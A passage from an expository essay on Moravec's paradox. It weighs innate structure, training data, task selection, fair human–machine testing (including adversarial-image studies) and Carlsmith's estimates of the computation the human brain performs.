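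The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* promoted the work as evidence that robots could use movement "rather than relying on massive computing power". In it, Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, said the team had determined the minimum number of neurons for difficult visual tasks. That claim is too strong, because the experiment shows only that the 36 neurons, which form one narrow layer in a network with thousands of other units, are enough for this model on these tasks. Another design might need fewer, and harder tasks might need many more.

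The model also failed a test that real bees pass, which was to recognise how differently angled bars were arranged in the four quarters of a pattern. MaBouDi and colleagues think it would need longer and more flexible scans, and perhaps a working memory, to combine information from different parts of the pattern. Their simulated bees always fly in a straight line at constant speed and see only green light. The researchers also chose which part of each pattern the model would scan, based on what real bees do. A robot would have to work out where to look, and the study does not show how much computation that would take.

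## The view that animals arrive better trained

The model bee needed training before it could tell even two simple signs apart. Real insects need less training because most of what they do is innate. Researchers who stress training think that innate abilities, together with the enormous amount that animals see, hear and touch as they grow up, explain much of the gap.

### What newborns can do

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. Neural networks of the time needed huge numbers of labelled examples, and one system that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than 10 million. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, to get as many answers in its first year. Many AI researchers concluded that children must have a much better way of learning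 from unlabelled experience. Zador thought even better learning could not explain the behaviour of animals that have hardly any time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders start life ready to hunt.

Some of his best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and when foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents.

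The evidence suggests that recognition is partly innate and partly learned. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one. But each animal still has to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador describes the innate part as scaffolding that makes this learning fast.

He also gave a reason to expect animals to have a lot of innate ability. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed. Learning is useful when the world changes faster than genes can adapt. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

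### Fitting a brain into a genome

If so much is innate, the genome has to carry it, and Zador calculated that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. DNA has four letters, so each one holds two bits:

3 billion letters × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. Naming the target of one connection means picking out one neuron in 100 billion, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would need:

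10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome stored nothing else and the list left out the strength of each connection. Zador rounds the gap up to at least a million. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold such a list, because the worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Its wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain.

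A mammal's genome must therefore contain compact rules that generate the wiring. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. The cortex also seems to repeat similar modules many times, which would save more space in the genome.

### Does a small genome favour instinct or learning?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. Dwarkesh Patel discussed it with Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy pointed to the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He called training language models on internet text "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for what animals inherit. Patel replied that DNA is too small to hold the knowledge in a brain, so evolution must mostly have found an algorithm for learning during life. Karpathy largely agreed.

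One of Zador's examples of a compact rule, "Find the network that plays Go as well as possible," fits Patel's reading better than Zador's. The rule is short only because it leaves everything about how to play to be learned.

The human genome is tiny compared with the brain's wiring, but it has room for about 140 copies of EfficientNet-B0, a working vision program that takes up about 5 megabytes. Storage limits therefore don't rule out an animal inheriting a good object recogniser, but its development would have to turn the genes into the right connections.

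In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested how much innate skill a small genome can carry. They trained a network with 636,010 parameters to read handwritten digits. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of any two units in the large network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the two networks in turn for 500 rounds. In each round, the large network trained on digits, the small one learned to reproduce its connections, and the large network started again from that approximate copy.

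With only 1,973 parameters, the small network could generate a large one that read 94% of digits correctly before any training. Full training gave about 98%. With 613 parameters, the score before training was still 79%. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found, on two other tasks, that tight compression need not harm performance. So compact rules can carry a specific skill, at least a simple one. But the digit experiment achieved only about 300-fold to 1,000-fold compression, far short of 600,000-fold. The method also feeds what each generation learned back into the genome, which natural evolution cannot do.

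The head start did not make the networks learn faster. On colour photographs in ten categories, a compressed network began at 76% accuracy instead of 10%, but from there it improved no faster than a network that had reached 76% from scratch. A network with wiring inherited from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random wiring. The researchers got better results by passing on only the early layers, which respond to simple features. With a compressed first layer from the colour photographs, a network reached 50% accuracy on house numbers in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of that layer. The experiment explains abilities present at birth, such as a colt's first steps, better than it explains fast learning, such as a child learning to recognise giraffes from one picture.

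Inherited structure could also speed up learning by providing the teaching signals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In this theory the cortex and several other regions start out nearly blank, while the mostly hardwired brainstem and hypothalamus produce the signals that train them.

The article also describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that needs very little built-in knowledge. The model starts with a detector for one thing making another move, and labels the likely cause as a hand. It then uses a built-in face detector to work out where people are looking, relying on their tendency to look at hands. The movement detector is so simple that it should take up little of a genome, and it replaces a large number of human labels.

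Byrnes's theory is far from proven, but it would explain why a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. It also fits the size of the genome, which can hold a simple learning rule and many small detectors. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that the genome has to contain both innate knowledge and the means of learning.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

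Human babies are an awkward case for Zador because they can do so little. Horses walk on their first day, while children take about a year. In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) argue that human brains are fairly mature at birth compared with those of other mammals, so they reject the usual explanation that babies are helpless because their brains are immature. They propose that babies spend these months learning general features of the world from raw experience. AI developers similarly train a large network on unlabelled data before adapting it to particular tasks.

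Cusack and colleagues estimate that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day. That comes to about 1.3 million objects in the first year, roughly the number of photographs in EfficientNet-B0's training set. Their proposal still needs testing, and they acknowledge as a difficulty that macaques are helpless for a shorter time but seem to develop similar visual representations.

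Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research for 12 years, measures a child's experience in bytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) compared the visual input over that time with the text used to train a large language model, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). LeCun (2025) repeated the comparison with more text and a much lower data rate per nerve fibre.

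| Version | Training text | Child's visual input | Input ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes in four years | about 58 |
| September 2025 | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes | 2 million fibres × 1 byte per second = 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes in four years | about 1.3 |

The child's lead almost disappeared in 18 months, mostly because LeCun cut the assumed rate tenfold. At half the later rate, or 1 megabyte a second in total, the child would have taken in less than the language model. By 2026 LeCun was describing the two amounts as about the same, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. That is still remarkable for the child, because someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 450,000 years to read the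 model's text.

Counting bytes overstates how much information a child receives, though, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing. If only 1% of the visual stream were new, the total would shrink to about 10¹² bytes, or roughly 1% of the text. Text is also repetitive, but much less so.

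LeCun accepts that video is redundant but argues, as Le (2025) summarises in *Model Distillation*, that learning without labels depends on redundancy. A network can learn by predicting a hidden part of its input from the rest only if the parts are related. Repetition also helps with the cup that casts a million different images. When a child turns a cup in their hands, hundreds of those images arrive in a row, and their continuity is a strong clue that they show one object. A collection of photographs usually shows each cup once. Nobody knows, though, how many bytes of video are worth one byte of text.

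### Learning by moving and acting

A labelled photograph pairs a picture with a word, while a moving animal continuously senses the consequences of its actions. For example, a child who pushes a cup off a table feels the push, watches the fall and hears the crash. An animal can also choose its next view, as bumblebees do when they scan the lower part of a pattern.

LeCun wants machines to learn from this kind of record. In remarks reported by Brown University (2026), he described a "world model" as a system that predicts what will happen next from the current state of the world and an imagined action. A machine could use such predictions to plan.

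Very little data of this kind exists for robots. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial, Ken Goldberg (2025) compared it with the text and images used to train large vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view that material. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that at current rates the gap would take 100,000 years to close.

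This figure shows the size of the shortage, but it is a poor forecast because it assumes that collection never speeds up. If yearly collection kept doubling every year, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years.

Goldberg sees problems with the obvious ways to get robot training data quickly. People can steer robots by remote control and record every motion, but this is slow. Simulation works well for flying and walking but badly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but precise finger movements are very hard to recover from two-dimensional images. He prefers to put robots to work on narrow jobs and save their data. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data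 Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) still describes a massive shortage of data, especially for dexterous work.

Ordinary video may make up for some of the training that machines lack. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the results for V-JEPA 2, a model that researchers trained on video and then adapted for robotics using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in two laboratories, without any data from the robots there. This is impressive for so little robot data, though the task is far easier than most housework.

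A comparison with children also suggests that the amount of data is only part of the problem. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which is less than two years of continuous experience. That is about twice as much as the largest dataset in Goldberg's comparison, and less than a tenth as much as Ambi's package sorters have. Yet the child can pick up most things in a kitchen. The child's experience is more varied than a package sorter's and includes touch, but inherited structure or a better way of learning probably matters too.

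### Counting evolution as training

Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for what neural networks do. A network that starts with random connections has to learn in one training run what an animal gets partly from its ancestors and partly from its own life. He described two nested loops that prepare an animal. In the outer loop, evolution adjusts the genome over generations, with the number of offspring as feedback. In the inner loop, each animal learns during its lifetime.

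If evolution counts as training, animals are not efficient learners, because their training includes the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Zador wrote in a set of slides, "Animal learning is no better than machine learning."

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts only part of this view. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he agreed that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. He recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although young children are mostly at home and see little variety. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Sutskever inferred that people may have a better learning method. His example is good evidence against inherited knowledge of these subjects, but evolution could still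 have produced the method, which may be compact enough to fit in a genome.

Training also uses computing power, so this explanation is close to Moravec's. Filming everything a child sees in four years at ten pictures a second would produce 576 million pictures. Training EfficientNet-B0 once on each picture would take about 55,000 years on a 1976 computer, and about 30% more computation than the network's standard training on labelled photographs. Early laboratories could not have done this training even if someone had recorded the pictures.

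The two explanations still differ on how well a fast computer with poor data should perform. If preparation matters most, the computer should stay behind animals until it gets something like their inheritance and experience. Unequal preparation can also distort comparisons between species, and some researchers think practice explains a chimpanzee's high scores in a memory game. A fairer test gives animals and machines the same experience and then compares what they have learned.

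## The view that the comparison itself misleads

Unequal training is only one of the problems that critics see in comparisons between people and machines. Some say that researchers compare the wrong tasks, while others accept the tasks but object to how researchers run the tests. Either fault could make a gap look larger or more mysterious than it is.

### Which tasks people talk about

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox, although many AI researchers repeat it as fact. A month later, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) presented the paradox as fact and repeated Moravec's evolutionary explanation for it.

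Narayanan argues that the popular version of the paradox, that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa, seems true because researchers ignore most of the tasks that would contradict it. Soccer is easy for people and hard for machines, so it makes a good test of progress. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for machines, and companies invest heavily in it because it makes people more productive. But hardly anyone discusses measuring the brightness of an image, which is easy for both, because a programmer can just write the code. Deciphering a lost script, which is hard for both, also gets little discussion because there is little progress to report.

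A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard. A task's difficulty for people then reveals nothing about its difficulty for machines. Now suppose researchers discuss 90 tasks from each of the two mixed groups and only 10 from each of the others. Among the tasks they discuss, the correlation is:

(10 × 10 − 90 × 90) ÷ (100 × 100) = −0.8

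That is a nearly perfect inverse rule, and it comes entirely from the choice of tasks. A forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, similarly attributes the paradox to the examples that come to mind most easily.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's evidence that reasoning is easy for machines included STRIPS, a 1970s system that could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs work in narrow settings with complete rules, but reasoning about everyday situations takes common sense, which believers in the paradox usually list among the things that are hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that a machine can't learn abstract reasoning as a separate skill, without the older abilities it depends on. He thinks feedback may matter more than biology. A chess program can play millions of games and find out who won each one, but nobody can grade millions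 of legal arguments quickly and accurately.

Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI, doubts it because the genome is too small to hold what a brain knows, which is much the same reason Patel gives. If they are right, Moravec was wrong to describe the brain as holding a billion years of experience, though evolution could still have made the brain very good at learning to see.

### A test nobody has run

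Narayanan proposes a simple test, which is to rate how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines, then plot the results. Choosing the sample is difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (2025) has a section on testing the paradox, but its evidence includes hand-picked examples such as surgery, plumbing and competitive sport. Surgery takes people years to learn, so it is a poor example of something easy for people and hard for machines.

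*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) is more systematic. It applies the paradox to the US labour market and uses differences between people to estimate how much evolution has shaped each skill. If evolution has perfected an old skill such as touch, nearly everyone should be about equally good at it, while newer skills should vary more. This measure is useful, but a list of jobs is a biased sample of skills because employers rarely pay for things that anyone can do in a second or that nobody can do.

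A better test might draw several hundred tasks at random from diaries of how people spend their days and a list of problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Researchers would choose the tasks before checking how machines do on them. They could rate human difficulty by the share of untrained adults who succeed, and machine difficulty by the computing and engineering needed to match an ordinary adult. They would also need to record how much research each task had received, to separate hard tasks from neglected ones. The results would support the popular paradox if tasks that are harder for people were strongly inclined to be easier for machines, and would support Narayanan if the two ratings were unrelated. Even if they were unrelated, Moravec's original contrast could still hold if perception and movement proved harder for machines than reasoning tasks that had received as much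 research.

Even this test's result would depend on how researchers count tasks. Measuring brightness could count as one task or as a thousand, one for each kind of picture. Adding more easy tasks would change the correlation without teaching researchers anything about machines.

### What attention does not explain

Selective attention can explain why the paradox looks like a general law, but not why particular tasks stayed hard through decades of well-funded work. Papert's group started on vision in 1966, and vision was a central problem for the field long before machines did it well. Chess also attracted talent and money, and machines mastered it much sooner. Narayanan's example of soccer also fits his argument poorly, since he says it interests researchers greatly and is still hard for machines. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years before he wrote, so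 that problem wasn't neglected either.

Robotics is a less clear case. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a press article, attributes part of the field's slower progress to having fewer resources than AI research. Some of the gap in physical skills may therefore reflect a difference in funding.

Narayanan's account of vision ends up supporting Moravec on computing power. He writes that researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind modern neural networks in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. The breakthrough came around 2012, after researchers began using graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. But he is right that Moravec's paradox did not predict this. Object recognition went from hard to fairly easy for machines in a few years, while its difficulty for people stayed the same.

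### Performance and competence

The other criticism applies even when everyone agrees on the task. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A failed test may indicate a lack of competence, or only that something interfered with performance.

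Babies' clumsiness can hide what they know. They drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but in experiments they stare longer at an object that seems to float in the air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect it to fall. Other differences in ability persist after a fairer test. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

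Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, wants comparisons with machines to take the same care. Researchers can give machines human limits, such as blurry side vision, or give people machine limits, such as a fixed list of answers. Sometimes they should give each side a different version of the task, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. Firestone points out that a small child, despite having a human brain, would score badly on a measure of how "brain-like" a program's behaviour is.

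People can also get too much credit. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's word for judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) proposed ways to measure human performance more carefully.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, turned similar concerns into a checklist. Researchers should:

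- isolate the property they want to study, since people and machines differ in many ways at once
- match the test conditions
- remember that a method that solves a task may not be the only one that can
- check whether a result holds for other tasks and images
- avoid assuming that machines solve problems as people do

One of their experiments shows that a network can score well on a test without learning the concept being tested. They trained a network to tell whether an outline was closed or had a gap, and it got 99.95% right, against about 88% for people. But its accuracy dropped to near chance when they changed the colour or width of the lines. A second network, which could examine only small patches of the image, still scored close to 90%. It relied on the loose ends of short lines, which in these pictures indicated an open shape.

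Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object, then cropped a little more. The share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while machine scores on the same crops fell by only 0.14. Ullman's group concluded that human vision relies on features the machines lacked. But they had chosen the crops by what people could recognise. When Funke and colleagues later let a network find its own smallest recognisable crops, the probability it gave to the right answer fell by 0.99. So the network also had a sharp limit, but it depended on different parts of the picture.

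### Altered pictures at a glance

Neural networks make some errors that look absurd to people. A researcher can make a network label a panda as a gibbon by changing many of the image's pixels very slightly, in a pattern calculated to cause the error. People still see a panda in the altered image. Many researchers took these "adversarial" images as evidence that machines recognize images very differently from people.

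Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested people under conditions closer to a network's. They gave a set of networks an extra layer that blurred pictures much as the eye does, then calculated changes to the pictures that would mislead ten networks at once. The changes were large enough for people to notice. The researchers then asked 38 people to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that limited further processing.

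The altered pictures might have caused mistakes simply by looking worse, so the researchers added two controls. In one, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern was just as strong but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. In the other, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, a person might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog.

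People chose the intended wrong answer more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. They also made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the controls, which had the same pattern upside down. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 did worse on them than on the controls. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the altered pictures correctly.

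The effect on people was real but small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people made errors 4 to 9 percentage points more often than with the upside-down control. The changes misled the two test networks, which had not been used to design them, 57% to 89% of the time.

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments without a time limit. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked which looked more like a named object, such as a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. With changes of at most 2 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, people chose the version altered towards the named object 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network did so 85.3% of the time. People are therefore slightly sensitive to the same patterns even with unlimited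 viewing time, but most of the gap between people and the network remained when both were given the same choice.

### Guessing a machine's answers

Networks also give confident labels to images that look like nothing in particular. One network labelled a pattern of black, white and grey bars as a crossword puzzle. A person could say "it looks a bit like a crossword", but the network had to pick from a fixed list. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, put the same restriction on 1,800 people in eight experiments.

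In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 nonsense images, each with two labels: the network's and one chosen at random from the other images' labels. They guessed the network's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%, and 98% of them did better than chance. When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them still beat chance. The result was similar when the researchers simply asked, "What is this?"

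These last results overstate the agreement because they count the people who beat chance, not the answers that matched the network's. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random gets one match on average, so two matches were enough to beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that blindfolded people would score about 45% by this method. In the experiments with 48 labels, people agreed with the network on about 10% of images, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 participants agreed with it on half of the images.

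Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong answers more tempting. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network on ten such images only 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% for people who saw random alternatives. The network had more than 99% confidence in its labels, even with 1,000 to choose from. The researchers picked the tempting labels by eye, which biased this test against agreement, just as random labels bias a test towards it. But when they made new images resembling television static, agreement fell to chance even without tempting labels. People can often see the colours and shapes that determine a network's label, but they treat them as only weak evidence of what the image shows.

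### A gap that survives fair testing

Firestone's main example of a real gap was judging whether two shapes are the same. Earlier researchers had trained nine networks on simple drawings, and all nine did little better than chance at this task. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network learned almost nothing from a million. Poor eyesight, a limited choice of answers or unsuitable pictures could not easily explain the failure.

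But Funke and colleagues trained a larger standard network, already trained on ordinary photographs, to solve these problems accurately with 28,000 examples per problem. The earlier failure was therefore due to particular networks and training methods, not to neural networks in general. With only 1,000 examples per problem, the network still did worse on same-or-different problems than on problems about position.

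A large difference in sample efficiency remains. Funke and colleagues argue that even this comparison is unfair, because the adults already had a lifetime of visual experience when they saw the six examples. Matching laboratory conditions cannot remove that advantage. Tests with distorted images and tests against young children also found gaps, though children have had less time to practise.

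## How much computation human vision takes

A fair test can show that a gap between people and machines is real, but not whether faster computers would close it. That depends partly on how much computation vision requires. Moravec's explanation could still account for the remaining gaps if human vision uses far more computation than machines have, but if machines already have enough, the gaps must have another cause.

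### Enough, not equal

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the most thorough estimate since Moravec's, based on published research and conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task the brain can do, given the right program.

He compared this to planning a bridge with only one existing bridge to study. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better engineer might need fewer. If the old bridge is steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it equals. Likewise, a brain-compute estimate gives an amount of computing power that would be enough, rather than the minimum, and it doesn't show how hard the program would be to find.

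Carlsmith used four methods:

- count the brain's signals and estimate the cost of imitating them (the mechanistic method)
- find a program that does the job of one part of the brain, then scale up its cost (the functional method)
- work out the most computation that physics allows on the brain's energy supply (the limit method)
- compare how fast brains and computers move information around (the communication method)

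### Counting the brain's signals

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. The fibre branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to send a spike of its own.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Many earlier estimates assumed that each neuron fires 10 or even 100 times a second, but Carlsmith thought 0.1 to 1 more likely, mainly because spikes cost energy. According to a 2003 calculation by Lennie that he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 a second would take more than the whole body uses. The lower rates give:

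10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

In the simplest model, each signal adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP to compute. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP to cover possible complications. For example, a synapse's effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and one researcher allotted 40 FLOP to that.

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

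A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, even when no signals arrive. The cost depends on how detailed the model of a neuron is:

| Model of a neuron | Cost per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in most neural networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
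| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many real firing patterns | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |

These totals cover the same range as the estimate for synapses. Carlsmith expected learning to fit within that range too, since several experts thought it would roughly double the computation needed to run a fixed network. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through chemicals that spread across groups of cells, but he did not expect these to add much because most are slower, less precise or less common.

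The estimate would rise if a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, not only when a spike arrives. Even at one FLOP per update, that would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

But counting parts can also produce a number that is far too high. Carlsmith tried the method on the V100, an Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. The method may overestimate the brain's computation too. The activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten independent patterns, so a program might not need to imitate each neuron. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower number more convincing than those for a higher one.

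A more basic problem is that nobody has shown that a model at this level of detail would behave like a brain. Researchers have had a wiring map of the tiny nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. But as of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's figure for the retina, 10⁹ operations per second, covers only the detection of edges and movement. Researchers now know that the retina can also anticipate where a moving object is going, signal when an expected flash doesn't appear, and adjust to a huge range of brightness.

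Carlsmith looked at two neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. Batty and colleagues trained the other on recordings from primates, and it explained about 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

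Carlsmith estimated that the salamander network needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and the primate network about 10⁸. The human retina has about a million ganglion cells, so the total is 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

These totals depend heavily on how many cells can share one network. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, nearly all of it in early layers whose results serve every cell. That is 2 × 10⁹ per cell in a typical experiment with about ten cells, but only about 10⁷ with 2,500 cells. Carlsmith used the lower figure, while the higher one would imply 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the retina. For the primate network, he assumed that every cell needs its own copy, which is probably wasteful.

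Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Ratios based on weight, volume or energy use fall in between.

Lowest: 10¹³ FLOP/s × 10³ = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Highest: 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 10⁶ = 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Applying the same ratios to Moravec's figure of 10⁹ gives only 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith took the higher range as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is too low.

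There is good reason to doubt it, because predicting exactly when each cell will fire probably takes much more computation than producing equally useful information about the picture. EfficientNet-B2, a slightly larger relative of the classifier that could have run on a 1976 computer, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten colour pictures a second. That is half what the salamander network needs, although EfficientNet-B2's pictures are 224 by 224 pixels and the salamander network's are only 50 by 50, in black and white. EfficientNet-B2 also does part of the retina's work, since it has to detect edges to name an object.

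### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Carlsmith's other functional estimate also starts from the classifier, on the assumption that it does part of the visual cortex's job. Running the classifier on ten pictures a second, about as fast as people can recognise them, takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

The estimate also has to allow for quality, because the classifier recognizes only 1,000 categories and does poorly on unusual photographs. BiT-L, a network that did better on such photographs, used about 100 times as much computation. Multiplying by 100 gives 10¹² FLOP/s for classifying pictures as well as a person does.

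Carlsmith then needed to know how much of the brain does this work. He estimated that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and assumed that it uses 1% of its capacity for classifying objects while it is doing so. That comes to between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 0.1% = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 0.01% = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

He repeated the calculation with more and less generous assumptions:

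| Case | Increase for quality | Share of the brain | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | 0.1% to 1% | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 100 times | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1,000 times | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith called two of these inputs, the increase for quality and the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes into classifying, "very made-up." He compared estimating that share to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The share may not have a true value.

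Classifiers resemble the visual cortex in that the early stages of both respond to edges at particular angles. A network trained to classify photographs can also predict about half of the explainable activity in the first visual area of a monkey's cortex. But in mice, activity in this area also reflects how the animal is moving. And when researchers recorded from 307 neurons in monkeys, what the animal saw explained more than 15% of the activity in only about half of them.

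The estimates also depend on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in one picture, uses about 300 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2. Basing the estimates on EfficientDet-D7 would raise them considerably, unless finding objects also takes up a larger share of the brain.

The intermediate figure of 10¹² FLOP/s is more useful than the whole-brain totals for judging machine vision, because it doesn't depend on how the brain divides its work. It still depends on a guess about quality.

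### The cost of one neuron

The signal-counting estimate assumes that a fairly simple model of a neuron is good enough. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) gave the best-known reason to doubt this. They measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial neural network needed to imitate it.

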